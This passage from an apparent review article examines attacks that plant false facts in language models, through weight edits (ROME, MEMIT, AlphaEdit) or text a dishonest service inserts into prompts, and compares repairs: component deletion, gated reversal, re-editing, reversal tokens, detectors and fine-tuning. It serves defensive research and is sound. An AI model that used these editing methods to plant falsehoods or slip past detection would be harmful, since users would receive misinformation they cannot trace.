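On zsRE questions, by contrast, the same deletion after MEMIT edits made the next token match the original model's in at least 98% of cases for every model except Llama 3, which reached 57%. The questions may partly explain the high match rates, since a model can begin its reply to almost any question with the same word. GPT-J matched on every prompt, but its KL divergence was still 0.52, compared with 0.07 after ROME edits.

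### How much of the matrix is left

This repair deletes the largest 2,162 of the matrix's 4,096 components, which is 53% of them by number and a larger share of the matrix's total squared weight. *O-Edit* (2024), a paper on sequential editing, cites a theorem that the closest approximation to a matrix at a given rank keeps its largest components and drops the rest. This repair instead keeps the smallest components, which compression would discard.

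None of these experiments tested a model's general ability after such a deep deletion. Youssef and colleagues ran their six standard tasks on Llama 3 only after ROME edits, with 15 components deleted from one matrix, whereas the repair for AlphaEdit deletes 2,162 components from each of five matrices. Jiang and colleagues ran six tasks on a MEMIT-edited Llama 3 and found little change, but they tested it only after their selective repair, which weakens parts of the large components and keeps the rest.

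In the printed examples, the models still produce fluent text. An edit had made Llama 3 place the Autonomous University of Madrid in Sweden, but with over half the components removed from five matrices, it again placed the university in "the city of Madrid". Other answers lost detail. The original model had called Zdeno Chára, an ice hockey player, the "Boston Bruins captain", and the repaired one called him "captain of the Czech Republic".

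The first-token measure misses much of this loss. Of the ten AlphaEdit examples, nine count as successful restorations, and in seven of those the matching token is "the". For example, the original Llama 3 continued "Concha Espina passed away at" with "the age of 70", while the repaired model continued it with "the age of 88". Matches on such a common word are weak evidence, so the 64% and 81% for AlphaEdit probably overstate how much knowledge came back. Only 8 of the 30 example answers for MEMIT, MEND and AlphaEdit match the original on every token shown, compared with 11 of 20 for ROME.

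### When the repairer doesn't know the method

A repairer who doesn't know which editing method was used can't choose k from these results. In GPT-2 XL, the best k was 1 for MEND, 11 for ROME, and 475 for a single AlphaEdit edit. Deleting 15 components would lower the share of answers restored after a MEND edit from 74% to 65%, and would probably leave an AlphaEdit edit in place. The repairer can instead start at k = 1 on a suspect prompt, raise k, and stop soon after the planted answer disappears. This avoids most of the damage that deleting more components does after MEND.

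The number of edited layers is a bigger obstacle, because Youssef and colleagues ran their two tests for finding an edited matrix only on ROME edits. Applying the AlphaEdit depth to all 32 layers of Llama 3 would discard over half the components of every candidate matrix, which would probably do far more harm than the edit.

The number of edited facts matters mainly for MEMIT. A k that suits one edit in Mistral is about a ninth of the best k for a thousand edits, and someone who has found one planted fact can't tell how many others there are. *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* concludes from a preliminary analysis that parameter edits are difficult to revert without the original model. This is a fair description of MEMIT edits in Qwen2.5 but too pessimistic for ROME edits in GPT-2 XL.

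Knowing that the attacker used AlphaEdit would open up another repair. Every AlphaEdit update lies entirely within the directions that P keeps, so Δ(I − P) = 0, where I is the identity matrix. It follows that

W'(I − P) = W(I − P)

Multiplying the edited matrix by I − P therefore removes every AlphaEdit edit at once and barely changes the output for preserved facts. In the 4 × 4 example, if P keeps only the fourth position of a key, the multiplication sets the fourth column of the edited matrix to zero. Keys 1 to 3 return the same output as before the attack, and key 4 loses its output.

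The repairer would not need to know any of the edited facts because, as Fang and colleagues point out, P doesn't depend on them. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) describes how the method computes P once from a fixed sample of preserved knowledge. A repairer could estimate P by running the edited model on similar text. The estimate would be slightly off if the attacker used a different sample or threshold. Edits in lower layers would also slightly change the keys in higher ones, so a little of each edit would remain.

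This repair erases everything the original W stored in the directions that P keeps, including part of the old answer. The loss would be greatest for facts whose keys lie mostly in those directions, which are also the facts that AlphaEdit can edit most effectively. Youssef and colleagues did not test it, and it would not work on ROME or MEMIT edits, which are not confined to those directions.

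## Undoing some edits while keeping others

A company that runs its own copy of a model may have edited it many times, to update office-holders or correct product details, before an attacker adds a few false facts to the same matrices. Deleting the largest singular components of a whole matrix removes the company's corrections along with the falsehoods. Jiang and colleagues measured this loss on Llama 3 8B with 100 ROME edits. After the deletion, the model's next token matched the edited model's on only 31% of the edits that should have stayed. This means the deletion had erased practically every edit, because the original model, which has none of the edits, already matched the edited model on 28% of a similar set of rephrased prompts.

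A September 2026 paper proposes a selective repair for someone who has only the edited model and a list of facts to undo. The repaired model should answer as the original model did for those facts, and as the edited model does for every other edited fact. The repairer has no list of the edits to keep, so can't directly check whether those edits have survived.

### Gating the entries of the singular vectors

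Deleting a singular component removes everything in it, and one component can hold parts of many facts. Jiang and colleagues therefore target individual entries of the singular vectors. They suppose that each edit uses only some of these entries, so a repairer could weaken those and leave the rest. They take this idea from AdaEdit, an editing method that works well even though it keeps only the top singular vectors of an update and only the largest entries within them.

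The repair starts with the SVD of the edited matrix and splits off the r largest components, 256 for GPT-2 XL and 512 for the larger models. The remaining components stay as they are. Each entry of each u and v in the split-off part then gets a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies it. All gates start at 0.9, and training moves them up or down. Afterwards, the repairer stretches each gated vector back to its original length, giving ũ and ṽ, and rebuilds the matrix:

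W_repaired = W_rest + σ₁ũ₁ṽ₁ᵀ + σ₂ũ₂ṽ₂ᵀ + … + σᵣũᵣṽᵣᵀ

Because of the stretching, every component keeps its original size σ, and the gates change only its direction.

Each entry of v corresponds to one position in the key, and each entry of u to one position in the output. Two edits in the same component can therefore be separated if their keys are large in different positions. Suppose a component has σ = 10 and v = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The planted fact has the key (1, 0, 0, 0) and a useful correction has the key (0, 1, 0, 0), so the component contributes 5 units of output to each. Training lowers the gate on the first entry of v to 0.1 and leaves the other gates at 0.9. The planted fact now gets 0.5 units and the correction 4.5. Rescaling v to length one raises these to 0.64 and 5.76. The correction ends up slightly too strong, which is safer than too weak for a fact that should stay. If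 both keys had been large in the same positions, gates on v could not have weakened one fact without the other.

Leaving out the stretching barely changed the results for the reversed edits but worsened them for the kept ones. With ROME edits from CounterFact in GPT-2 XL, agreement on the kept edits fell from 74% to 61%.

For GPT-J's 4,096 by 16,384 matrix, the repairer trains about 10.5 million gates on prompts for at most 50 facts. With that many gates, training could easily find values that fix only the exact prompts it used.

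### What the gates are trained to do

Training uses two losses. The reference loss is the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities of a target model and those of the repaired model, averaged over the prompts for the listed facts. Ideally the target would be the original model, but the repairer doesn't have it, so the target is the edited model after global deletion of the same r components.

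The second loss limits side effects. ROME and similar methods insert a fact at the last token of the subject, so a repair should change the matrix's output only at that token. For every other token in the prompt, the loss penalises the squared length of the difference between the old and new outputs of the top components. The total loss is a weighted sum of the two.

During training, Jiang and colleagues also add a small random vector to the key at the subject's last token so that the gates also work for slightly different keys. For methods that change several matrices, they repair the highest layer first, write the result back into the model, and then move down to the next one.

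Without the reference loss, the gates changed almost nothing. Without the side-effect loss, agreement on the kept edits in Llama 3 dropped from 84% to 30%, about the same as after global deletion, and agreement on the reversed facts dropped from 76% to 67%. The method's ability to undo some edits while keeping others thus depends heavily on the side-effect loss, which contains no information about the edits to keep.

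The gates are trained to match global deletion, so they also learn any wrong answers it gives, which limits what the repair can restore. In GPT-J after MEMIT edits from CounterFact, the gated repair and the deletion each matched the original model on 40% of the reversed facts.

### Gating compared with re-editing

An alternative is to edit the listed facts again. As a baseline, Jiang and colleagues used AlphaEdit to edit each listed fact towards the next-token probabilities of the same globally repaired model. This removes one difficulty of a counter-edit, since the repairer doesn't have to know the former answer, but it still leaves a residue, as any inexact counter-edit does.

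They used the same models as in their deletion tests, each with 100 edits from CounterFact or zsRE, and reversed either 50 facts together or one at a time. The table shows some of the results for 50 facts on rephrased prompts. A kept edit counts as preserved when the model's next token after the reversal matches the edited model's, and a reversed fact counts as restored when that token matches the original model's.

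| Model, editing method, dataset | Kept: deletion | Kept: re-editing | Kept: gating | Restored: deletion | Restored: re-editing | Restored: gating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, ROME, CounterFact | 31% | 91% | 84% | 79% | 76% | 76% |
| Llama 3, MEMIT, CounterFact | 24% | 77% | 55% | 61% | 59% | 59% |
| GPT-2 XL, ROME, CounterFact | 21% | 85% | 74% | 95% | 85% | 96% |
| GPT-J, MEMIT, CounterFact | 18% | 94% | 58% | 40% | 41% | 40% |
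| Llama 3, ROME, zsRE | 4% | 86% | 87% | 79% | 61% | 73% |
| Llama 3, MEMIT, zsRE | 4% | 47% | 49% | 57% | 38% | 47% |
| GPT-2 XL, ROME, zsRE | 4% | 47% | 77% | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| GPT-J, MEMIT, zsRE | 18% | 79% | 69% | 100% | 100% | 98% |

The two selective methods, re-editing and gating, restored about as many facts as global deletion in most cases and kept far more of the other edits. On CounterFact, re-editing preserved those edits better than gating, with lower KL divergence in all 20 combinations of model and editing method. On zsRE, gating usually preserved more, and the main exception was GPT-J edited with MEMIT or AlphaEdit.

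Jiang and colleagues write in the main text that their method gives "better and more stable preservation of the remaining edits", especially when reversing 50 zsRE facts. This holds for zsRE but not for CounterFact, where re-editing is generally stronger, as they note in their appendix.

They suggest that re-editing does worse on zsRE because it adds new edits on top of old ones without using any information about the old ones, which does more damage when subjects recur. This fits how the editing methods work. When a prompt names the subject first, the key at the subject's last token doesn't depend on the rest of the prompt. If an attacker changed the Space Needle's location and the company corrected its height, both edits changed the output for the same key, so a new edit to the location can easily disturb the height.

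The settings may also explain some of the difference. The weight on the side-effect loss was 10,000 for 50 zsRE facts and 100 for 50 CounterFact facts, whereas re-editing used AlphaEdit's defaults throughout. A repairer who can't see the edits to keep has no direct way to tune this weight. The weight may also explain an odd result in GPT-J after SimIE edits from CounterFact, where gating preserved 85% of the other edits when reversing 50 facts but only 75% when reversing one fact, for which the weight was 1.

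Jiang and colleagues ran the 50-fact test only twice per combination, so small differences in the table mean little. For example, gating restored an average of 76% of facts in Llama 3 after ROME edits, but the two runs gave 68% and 84%.

Re-editing is the better choice for undoing a single planted fact. It restored about as many facts as gating and usually kept at least 96% of the other edits. In Llama 3 after SimIE edits from CounterFact, re-editing kept 99% of the other edits and gating kept 93%. The gap was much wider in GPT-J after AlphaEdit edits, where re-editing kept 99% and gating kept 56%.

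Re-editing with AlphaEdit worked better than re-editing with the attacker's method. For Llama 3 after ROME edits from zsRE, re-editing with ROME preserved 25% of the other edits, while AlphaEdit preserved 86%. After MEMIT edits from CounterFact, re-editing with MEMIT restored 10% of the listed facts, while AlphaEdit restored 59%. An exact counter-edit would need the attacker's method, but these counter-edits aimed at an approximate target, and AlphaEdit's projection probably limits the damage. Jiang and colleagues add that a repairer using AlphaEdit doesn't need to identify the attacker's method. The repairer still needs to know which layers the attacker changed, because the experiments applied AlphaEdit to the same layers.

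### Fifty facts out of a thousand

With more edits in the same matrices, separating them gets harder. In a further test, Jiang and colleagues made 1,000 edits and reversed 50, leaving 950 to keep. They left out ROME, which performs poorly after so many sequential edits. These are the results for CounterFact on rephrased prompts:

| Model and editing method | Kept: re-editing | Kept: gating | Restored: deletion | Restored: re-editing | Restored: gating |
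|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, SimIE | 75% | 36% | 94% | 78% | 92% |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 74% | 61% | 82% | 73% | 79% |
| GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit | 89% | 76% | 82% | 79% | 80% |
| Llama 3, SimIE | 81% | 63% | 83% | 80% | 81% |
| Llama 3, MEMIT | 100% | 28% | 63% | 0% | 30% |
| Llama 3, AlphaEdit | 56% | 44% | 56% | 62% | 55% |

In the first row, gating restored nearly all the listed facts, but the model no longer matched the edited model on about 600 of the 950 edits that should have stayed. Re-editing kept many more of those edits but restored fewer facts. On zsRE, gating kept more edits than re-editing, such as 81% against 58% in GPT-2 XL edited with AlphaEdit.

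Neither method worked in Llama 3 after 1,000 MEMIT edits. Re-editing "kept" 100% only because it changed almost nothing. The edited model itself may have been broken, in which case preserving its output would be pointless. After 100 MEMIT edits, it agreed with the original model on 21% of rephrased prompts, but after 1,000 it agreed on none, and the KL divergence was about 17. Global deletion still restored 63% of the tested facts.

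Jiang and colleagues attribute these failures to more edits sharing the same entries as the number of edits grows. *One Mask to Rule Them All* also suggests that edits have something in common. Holmov and colleagues trained one on/off mask over the entries of an edited matrix, using thousands of practice edits whose original answers they knew. In GPT-2 XL, the mask set 10% of the entries to zero and restored the original model's top answer for 77% of ROME edits it had not been trained on. Applying the mask before the edit reduced the success rate of edits from 98% to 38%.

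If one set of weights supports nearly every edit, a repair that changes those weights will probably weaken the useful edits too. Selective reversal may still be possible, because an edit could also depend on weights of its own. The good results with 100 ROME edits suggest that many do. But the mask would be a poor tool for the company with mixed edits, since it also works on facts that weren't used to create it, whether they are planted or useful.

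### Whether the planted fact is gone

A repairer usually doesn't know the attacker's exact prompt, so Jiang and colleagues trained the gates on rephrased prompts. They then tested the repaired models on the prompts used to make the edits. This shows whether the repair works for the fact in general or only for the wording used in training.

| ROME edits, 50 facts reversed by gating | GPT-2 XL | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
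|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact, rephrased prompts | 96% | 84% | 76% |
| CounterFact, original editing prompts | 59% | 49% | 46% |
| zsRE, rephrased prompts | 97% | 95% | 73% |
| zsRE, original editing prompts | 71% | 80% | 56% |

Before the repair, the models gave the original answer to the editing prompts in 0% to 20% of cases, so the repair clearly affects more than its training prompts. Jiang and colleagues conclude that it reverses the edited fact rather than just fitting the prompts. That conclusion is too strong for CounterFact, where Llama 3 failed to return to its original next token on more than half of the attacker's prompts, with an average KL divergence of 2.2. They don't report how many of those failures still produced the planted answer.

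In the 1,000-edit test on Llama 3 after SimIE edits, global deletion restored 76% of the facts on the original editing prompts, compared with 52% for gating and 47% for re-editing. Selective methods keep the other edits but leave more of the targeted one in place.

Adding random vectors during training helped, lowering the KL divergence on Mistral's CounterFact editing prompts from 2.9 to 1.4. Gating both sides of each component also helped. In Llama 3, gates on v alone restored 74% of CounterFact facts on rephrased prompts, nearly as many as the full method, but only 12% on the editing prompts, compared with 46% for the full method. Testing a repair only on the prompts used to make it would have hidden this difference.

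The gates are trained on one token, and Jiang and colleagues defend this with the forced-first-token test, in which about half of the later tokens matched. In one of their ten-token examples, the edited GPT-2 XL continued "Sal Mosca is incredible at" with "singing opera". The original and the repaired model both wrote "what he does. He's a great coach", although Mosca was a jazz pianist. In Llama 3, an edit had changed the restaurants the model named around Hamilton Heights, in New York, to chains such as Subway and Taco Bell. The repair brought back the original's "famous Sylvia's", but the output ended slightly differently.

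Some edits counted as preserved never worked on the rephrased prompt. When asked on what continent Kolobar Nunatak was found, both the edited GPT-2 XL and the repaired model began, "The answer is that it is a city in the". This edit counts as preserved because the score compares the two outputs, regardless of whether either contains the inserted answer.

### General ability

Jiang and colleagues tested Llama 3 on six standard tasks and found little change after the gated repair. But they compared the repaired model only with the edited one, so a repair could pass this test even if it left damage from the edits in place.

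The damage may be slight for MEMIT, the method used in that check. Holmov and colleagues measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text. In GPT-2 XL it was 17.8 before editing and 17.9 after MEMIT edits. After ROME edits it averaged 44.5, and their mask lowered it only to 25.7. ROME can therefore do much more general harm than the PoisonGPT benchmark result suggests, at least in a small model, and comparing only with the edited model would not reveal it.

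### Keeping edits apart in the first place

A company that logged its own edits can roll the model back and insert its corrections again, so it doesn't need selective reversal or any knowledge of what the attacker planted. If it has no trusted copy, it can delete the largest components of the edited matrix instead of rolling back, but the corrections then go into a matrix that has lost some of what it held.

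Storing corrections outside the original weights makes it easier to undo some edits while keeping others. The system in *Reversible Lifelong Model Editing via Semantic Routing-Based LoRA* keeps each edit in its own small module beside the frozen weights, so removing one edit can't damage another. The paper demonstrates this on just five questions, deleting four edits and keeping one. If an attacker changed the frozen weights, the company could replace them with a clean copy and keep the modules.

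An operator could also leave the useful edits alone by placing the trained vectors from Baser and colleagues only before questions about suspect facts. On Llama 3 after MEMIT edits, the vectors recovered the original model's top answer for 84% of test facts, compared with 62% for the mask. But Baser and colleagues used the original model to train the vectors and did not test a model with both useful and harmful edits.

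### Finding the facts to undo

Every result for gating and re-editing assumes a correct list of the facts to reverse. Jiang and colleagues leave it to existing detectors to produce this list, and say they did not study how a detector's errors would affect the repair.

*Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) trains classifiers that use a model's hidden states and output probabilities for a fact to detect whether it was edited. In tests on two models, four editing methods and two datasets, the classifiers worked reliably even with little training data, and also when the training and test data came from different models and datasets. The paper leaves open how well a classifier trained on one editing method would recognise edits made with another, which matters when the repairer doesn't know the attacker's method.

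Such a detector also can't distinguish a falsehood from a correction, since both are edits. The repairer has to check each detected answer against an outside source, which is easy for a public fact like the location of the Space Needle but harder for a company's internal facts.

Mistakes in either step carry through to the repaired model. If a useful correction gets onto the list, the repair undoes it. If an unedited fact gets onto the list, training pushes the model towards the answer it gives after global deletion, which may be worse than its current answer. If a planted fact is missing from the list, the repair treats it as an edit to keep. In the Llama 3 experiment with 100 ROME edits from CounterFact, it would then have roughly the same 84% to 91% chance of surviving as a legitimate correction.

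## Undoing false facts hidden in the prompt

Deletion, gating and re-editing all change a model's weights, but a model can give a planted answer even if its weights haven't been edited. Many people use language models through a service that adds text to their question before passing it on. If that text contains a false statement, the model will often repeat it. The user sees only the question and the answer, so they can't tell where the falsehood came from.

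### How an in-context edit works

In-context knowledge editing (IKE) puts a new fact in front of the question, together with 32 worked examples that show the model how to use it. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *How to Make LLMs Forget*, print an edit that changes the mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux, a French actress, from French to English. Each example pairs a "new fact" with a completed prompt. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes three kinds, all of which occur in the Darrieux edit:

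| Kind of example | New fact | Completed prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Copy | The mother tongue of Dominique Zardi is Dutch | The mother tongue of Dominique Zardi is Dutch |
| Update | The mother tongue of Daniel Pennacchioni is Russian | The native language of Daniel Pennacchioni is Russian |
| Retain | Daniel Darc is a native speaker of Dutch | Léon Blum is a native speaker of French |

The copy example repeats the new fact, the update example applies it to a different wording, and the retain example keeps a different person's language unchanged. The false statement about Darrieux follows these examples. The user's prompt, "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is", comes last, and the model completes it with "English".

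The examples in an IKE prompt mainly keep the edit from spreading to other facts. Youssef, Seifert and Schlötterer (2026), in *Persuasion Tokens for Editing Factual Knowledge in LLMs*, compared IKE with simply stating the false fact, using four models of 6 to 14 billion parameters. The bare statement made the planted answer more probable than the original one in 96% to 100% of cases, so an attacker who doesn't mind side effects can plant a fact with one sentence. But on prompts about similar subjects, the bare statement reduced how often the models preferred the right answer from 83% to 89% of the time without any edit to 37% to 53%. With the examples, the figure was 74% to 84%.

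Larger models are vulnerable too. Mao, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *EditRisk-Bench*, the benchmark of malicious edits cited earlier, that GPT-4 repeated 93% of the facts planted with IKE and DeepSeek-R1 repeated 91%. On questions that required combining several facts, only about 29% of each model's answers matched the planted facts.

### Why repairing the weights does nothing

An in-context edit puts the false fact in the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged. The checksum of the service's model therefore still matches, its difference D from the trusted copy is zero in every tensor, and a rollback changes nothing. The planted answer reaches the output through attention, which carries information from the inserted text to the user's prompt. Deleting singular components from the weight matrices would only damage the model.

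Removing the inserted text from the prompt exactly restores the model's original answer and probabilities, on this prompt and all others. Anyone who can read the full prompt and recognise the inserted text can do this, but the user can't see the full prompt, and the model receives the attacker's text and the user's question as one sequence of tokens.

Because the weights are intact, a repairer who can run the model on the question without the false fact can also get its former answer. That answer isn't available after a weight edit. The repairer can use it as the target for training a repair and to measure how well the repair works.

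### Detecting the edit from ten probabilities

Youssef and colleagues first tried to detect such edits using only the model's output. They assumed the user sees the answer and the probabilities of the ten most likely next tokens, which some commercial models provide. They took 2,000 IKE edits from CounterFact and the same 2,000 prompts without the inserted text. They used half of each set to train a logistic regression, a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of the ten probabilities, and tested it on the other half.

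Precision is the share of flagged prompts that contained an edit, recall is the share of edits that the classifier flagged, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. The last column can be calculated from precision and recall because half the test prompts were unedited.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Unedited prompts flagged by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 88% | 85% | 86% | 11% |
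| GPT-J | 83% | 83% | 83% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80% | 86% | 83% | 21% |

The classifier relies on the model's certainty, which Youssef and colleagues expected an edit to raise. They found a related effect in GPT-2 XL when they converted each layer's output into a ranking of possible next tokens and tracked the rank of the final answer. The rank kept changing up to the last layer without an edit, but stopped changing after layer 29 of 48 when there was one.

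False alarms matter more when edits are rare. If one prompt in a hundred contained an edit, the Llama classifier would flag about 0.9 edited and 21 unedited prompts per hundred, so only 4% of the flagged prompts would be edited.

A bigger weakness is that the unedited prompts had no context and averaged 8 tokens, while the edited ones averaged 877. The classifier may have learned to recognise any long context that contains the answer, in which case it would also flag a question that came with a correct encyclopedia article. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites an experiment in which six models abandoned the answer they had learned in over 60% of cases when some context came first, whether or not it was relevant. A fair test would include unedited prompts that contain ordinary documents.

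Mao and colleagues confirmed that classifiers can detect IKE edits from output probabilities alone, but found that these classifiers don't generalise well to editing methods they weren't trained on.

The same ten most likely tokens may also include the answer the model would have given without the edit. In GPT-J, they did in more than 60% of cases. A user can't tell which of the ten it is, but because it was often there, Youssef and colleagues tried to recover it.

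### Training a token that makes the model ignore what came before

A model turns each token into a vector, its embedding, before the first layer. Youssef and colleagues add a new token to the vocabulary, with an embedding that corresponds to no word, and train only that embedding while the weights stay frozen. In Llama 3.1 8B this means adjusting 4,096 numbers. They call the result a continuous reversal token. It goes between the inserted text and the user's prompt:

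inserted text + reversal token + user's prompt

Training compares three sets of next-token probabilities. P_o is what the model gives for the user's prompt alone, P_r is what it gives for the full sequence above, and P_n is what it gives for the reversal token followed by the prompt, with no inserted text. Training minimises

KL(P_r ‖ P_o) + KL(P_n ‖ P_o)

The first term makes the model answer as if the inserted text were absent. The second keeps the token from changing answers when there is nothing to reverse. The token is trained on the same CounterFact edits as the classifier, so it learns to make many different edits ineffective rather than to produce a particular answer.

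Someone who can only type text can't use a token that isn't in the vocabulary, so Youssef and colleagues also look for existing tokens with the same effect, which they call discrete reversal tokens. They first train an ordinary token's embedding to reverse edits, penalising unnecessary changes, and note which of its entries change most. They then train a new embedding that has to stay close to the vocabulary in all the other entries. Finally, they find the ten nearest real tokens, giving more weight to the entries that changed most in the first step, and keep the one that works best on validation prompts.

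### How many answers came back

The experiments used one to ten reversal tokens, with five random starting points for each number of tokens, and measured reversal accuracy on the next token. The table averages are over all 50 runs.

| Model | No token | Continuous, average | Continuous, best run | Discrete, average | Discrete, best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 1.9% | 66.7% | 82.9% | 38.3% | 78.6% |
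| GPT-J | 2.2% | 80.8% | 84.3% | 42.9% | 73.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.6% | 83.7% | 86.0% | 0.6% | 0.9% |

Continuous tokens worked reliably in the two larger models, GPT-J and Llama 3.1, where a single token restored 79% to 82% of answers on average. In GPT-2 XL, the result depended heavily on the starting point. The abstract's "over 80%" therefore describes an average run in the larger models but only a good run in GPT-2 XL. By contrast, GPT-2 XL was the easiest model to restore when the same group deleted singular components after ROME edits.

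Results with discrete tokens depended on which token a run happened to find. In GPT-2 XL, four of the five single-token runs restored about 4% of answers, while the fifth restored 76% after finding the special marker that often comes at the start of a training document. In GPT-J, the run that found this marker restored 61%, and the others restored about 4%. Youssef and colleagues suggest that the marker works because it signals a new context, so the model treats what follows as a fresh text.

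The marker only partly cuts off the inserted text. In a sample of 100 edits to GPT-2 XL, the user's prompt received 15% of the attention it would have had without the edit, and adding the marker raised this to 38%. In Llama 3.1 the marker didn't help, possibly because of differences in training, and no other token from the vocabulary worked either.

### The effect on prompts without an edit

A user who doesn't know whether a service has tampered with a prompt would have to use the token every time. On prompts with no inserted text, the continuous tokens changed the model's next token in 16% of cases in GPT-2 XL, 14% in GPT-J and 9% in Llama 3.1. The discrete tokens changed it in 24% to 30% of cases. These side effects are large, given that most prompts don't need the token.

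Youssef and colleagues recommend adding the token only when the classifier suspects an edit. They don't test this combination, but their figures give a rough estimate if the two kinds of error are independent. In Llama 3.1, the classifier catches 86% of edits and the token restores 84% of those, so about 72% of edited prompts would return to the original answer. Among unedited prompts, 21% would get the token by mistake and 9% of those would have their answers changed, or about 2% overall. Compared with always adding the token, this would reverse about 12 percentage points fewer edits but avoid most of the side effects.

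### Who could add the token

Youssef and colleagues describe the threat of a service that edits the user's prompt, either because its operator is dishonest or because someone else has broken in. They list as a limitation that users may lack the model access the method requires. The problem is broader than access, because each party who might add the token either can't or has a better option.

The user can type a discrete token at the start of a question, and it ends up in the right position if the service puts its text in front. But discrete tokens failed completely in Llama 3.1, and the operator could strip the token, repeat the false statement after the question, or rewrite the question. Finding the token also requires a copy of the model, and anyone who has one can ask it the question directly. A user of a commercial model can often ask it directly through the company that made it. Comparing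 that answer with the service's answer would also be a simple test for tampering, as long as both come from the same version of the model.

A dishonest operator has no reason to add the token. If an intruder has altered an honest operator's prompt template, the operator can read the template and delete the false statement, which restores the original answers exactly.

The model's developer could build reversal tokens into the vocabulary and insert them automatically, but it would have to rely on the service's operator to mark where the user's question begins. A dishonest operator could label the whole prompt, including the false statement, as the user's question. The token would then come before the false statement instead of after it.

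The method in *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens* (2025) is better suited to an honest service that passes on text from strangers, such as web pages, emails or search results. The model's developer trains and releases a few special tokens, and each service decides whether to use them. They cut the success rate of injected instructions to between a tenth and a half of the rate with other defences that need no retraining, such as reminding the model of its task. The method assumes that the user is benign and that the malicious text is in the retrieved data, so it offers no protection against the operator.

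### What happens to useful context

Services also add text to prompts for legitimate reasons. Suppose a model learned that Olaf Scholz is the German chancellor. When a user asks who holds the office, the service may retrieve a recent article naming Friedrich Merz. A reversal token after the article would push the model back to "Olaf Scholz", because the token is trained to reproduce the answer the model gives without context. Nothing in the loss rewards using a correct document. The token would probably also weaken the effect of any instructions and conversation turns that come before it.

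The reported side effects of 9% to 16% don't include this harm, because the unedited prompts in that test had no context to lose. For a service built around retrieved documents, the harm could easily outweigh the benefit, since most of its answers should come from those documents.

Placing the token after the untrusted text and before the trusted documents might keep the documents usable. But this requires identifying the untrusted text, which could then be left out instead. The token is most useful when the untrusted text is needed for one purpose, such as summarising a web page, but the model should answer a separate factual question from memory.

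### Later tests and related methods

Mao and colleagues applied prompt-based reversal to IKE edits in 2026. Recovery was partial and worked better on larger models, but they described the performance as unstable and sensitive to the prompting strategy.

Youssef, Seifert and Schlötterer have shortened the attack prompt by replacing the 32 examples with persuasion tokens, which are trained embeddings placed before and after the new fact. In Qwen2.5 7B, this cut the average prompt from 959 tokens to 58. In all four models, the planted answer became more probable than the original in at least 99.9% of CounterFact cases, and the edits affected similar subjects less than IKE's did. The researchers acknowledge that shorter prompts could make injection attacks easier and point to existing defences, but they didn't test reversal tokens on these edits. A reversal token trained on prompts with 32 examples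 may not work as well on these shorter ones.

Other researchers steer the model's internal activations instead of adding tokens. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) uses 27 relations to derive a single vector that can make a model copy from its context or ignore it and recall what it already knew, and finds copying easier to induce than recall. That fits the results for in-context edits, which almost always succeed, while even the best reversal run left 14% of answers unrestored. Like continuous tokens, steering requires access to the running model, so it doesn't help users when the operator is the attacker.

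It is uncertain whether such a repair carries over to other kinds of question. In *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026) studied how strongly a claim's stated authority sways a model towards the context. Exchanging activations along a learned direction reproduced part of that effect. The direction closed 57% of the gap when it was learned on the task under test, but only 9% when it was learned on a different task.

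Youssef and colleagues tested their method on a second dataset, MQuAKE, whose questions depend on chains of facts. In one example, the inserted false facts are that the BBC first broadcast *Grey's Anatomy*, that Narendra Modi directs the BBC, that he is Australian and that Australia's capital is Oderzo, an Italian town. On these edits, continuous tokens restored 64% of answers in Llama 3.1, 20 percentage points less than on CounterFact, but 96% in GPT-2 XL and nearly 100% in GPT-J. As with the zsRE questions after MEMIT edits, the near-perfect scores may be partly due to generic first tokens.

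## Fine-tuning an edited model on unrelated data

People who download an open model often fine-tune it for their own task before using it. If that training also removed planted facts, it would be the easiest repair available. The new owner wouldn't need a trusted copy of the weights, a list of suspect facts or knowledge of the editing method, and wouldn't even have to know that the model had been edited.

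Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Edits Decay in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, tested how well edits survive fine-tuning on unrelated data. They edited GPT-2 XL, GPT-J, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, using MEMIT or AlphaEdit to insert 100, 1,000 or 10,000 facts from CounterFact or zsRE. They then trained the edited models on 170,000 commonsense questions about topics such as everyday physics and social situations. They also edited a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 but didn't train it further because so few edits worked. In all, they report 232 combinations of model, dataset, editing method, number of edits and type of fine-tuning.

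### Full fine-tuning, LoRA and DoRA

Full fine-tuning updates every weight in the model. LoRA freezes each chosen matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product it adds to W. Cheng and colleagues gave B eight columns and A eight rows, so the change to W has rank at most eight. For a matrix of the shape that ROME edits in GPT-J, this means training about 164,000 numbers instead of 67 million. DoRA splits W into the lengths and directions of its columns. It trains the lengths directly and adjusts the directions with a low-rank addition like LoRA's.

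LoRA and DoRA leave the edited matrix unchanged and store their changes in a separate adapter. Developers often share adapters as small files that users load on top of a base model. Anyone who removes the adapter or swaps it for another gets back the edited model, with its planted facts at full strength.

### How many edits survived

Cheng and colleagues counted a CounterFact edit as successful if the model rated the planted object above the original one. For zsRE, the inserted answer had to be the model's most probable answer. The zsRE answers are true, so a model that nobody has edited already gives many of them, and the results after training make sense only next to that starting level. These are the success rates for some of the tests with 1,000 edits:

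| Model, editing method, dataset | Never edited | Edited | Edited, then LoRA | Edited, then full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, AlphaEdit, zsRE | 45.6% | 93.2% | 50.5% | 24.4% |
| Llama 2, AlphaEdit, CounterFact | 11.4% | 99.1% | 52.4% | 48.6% |
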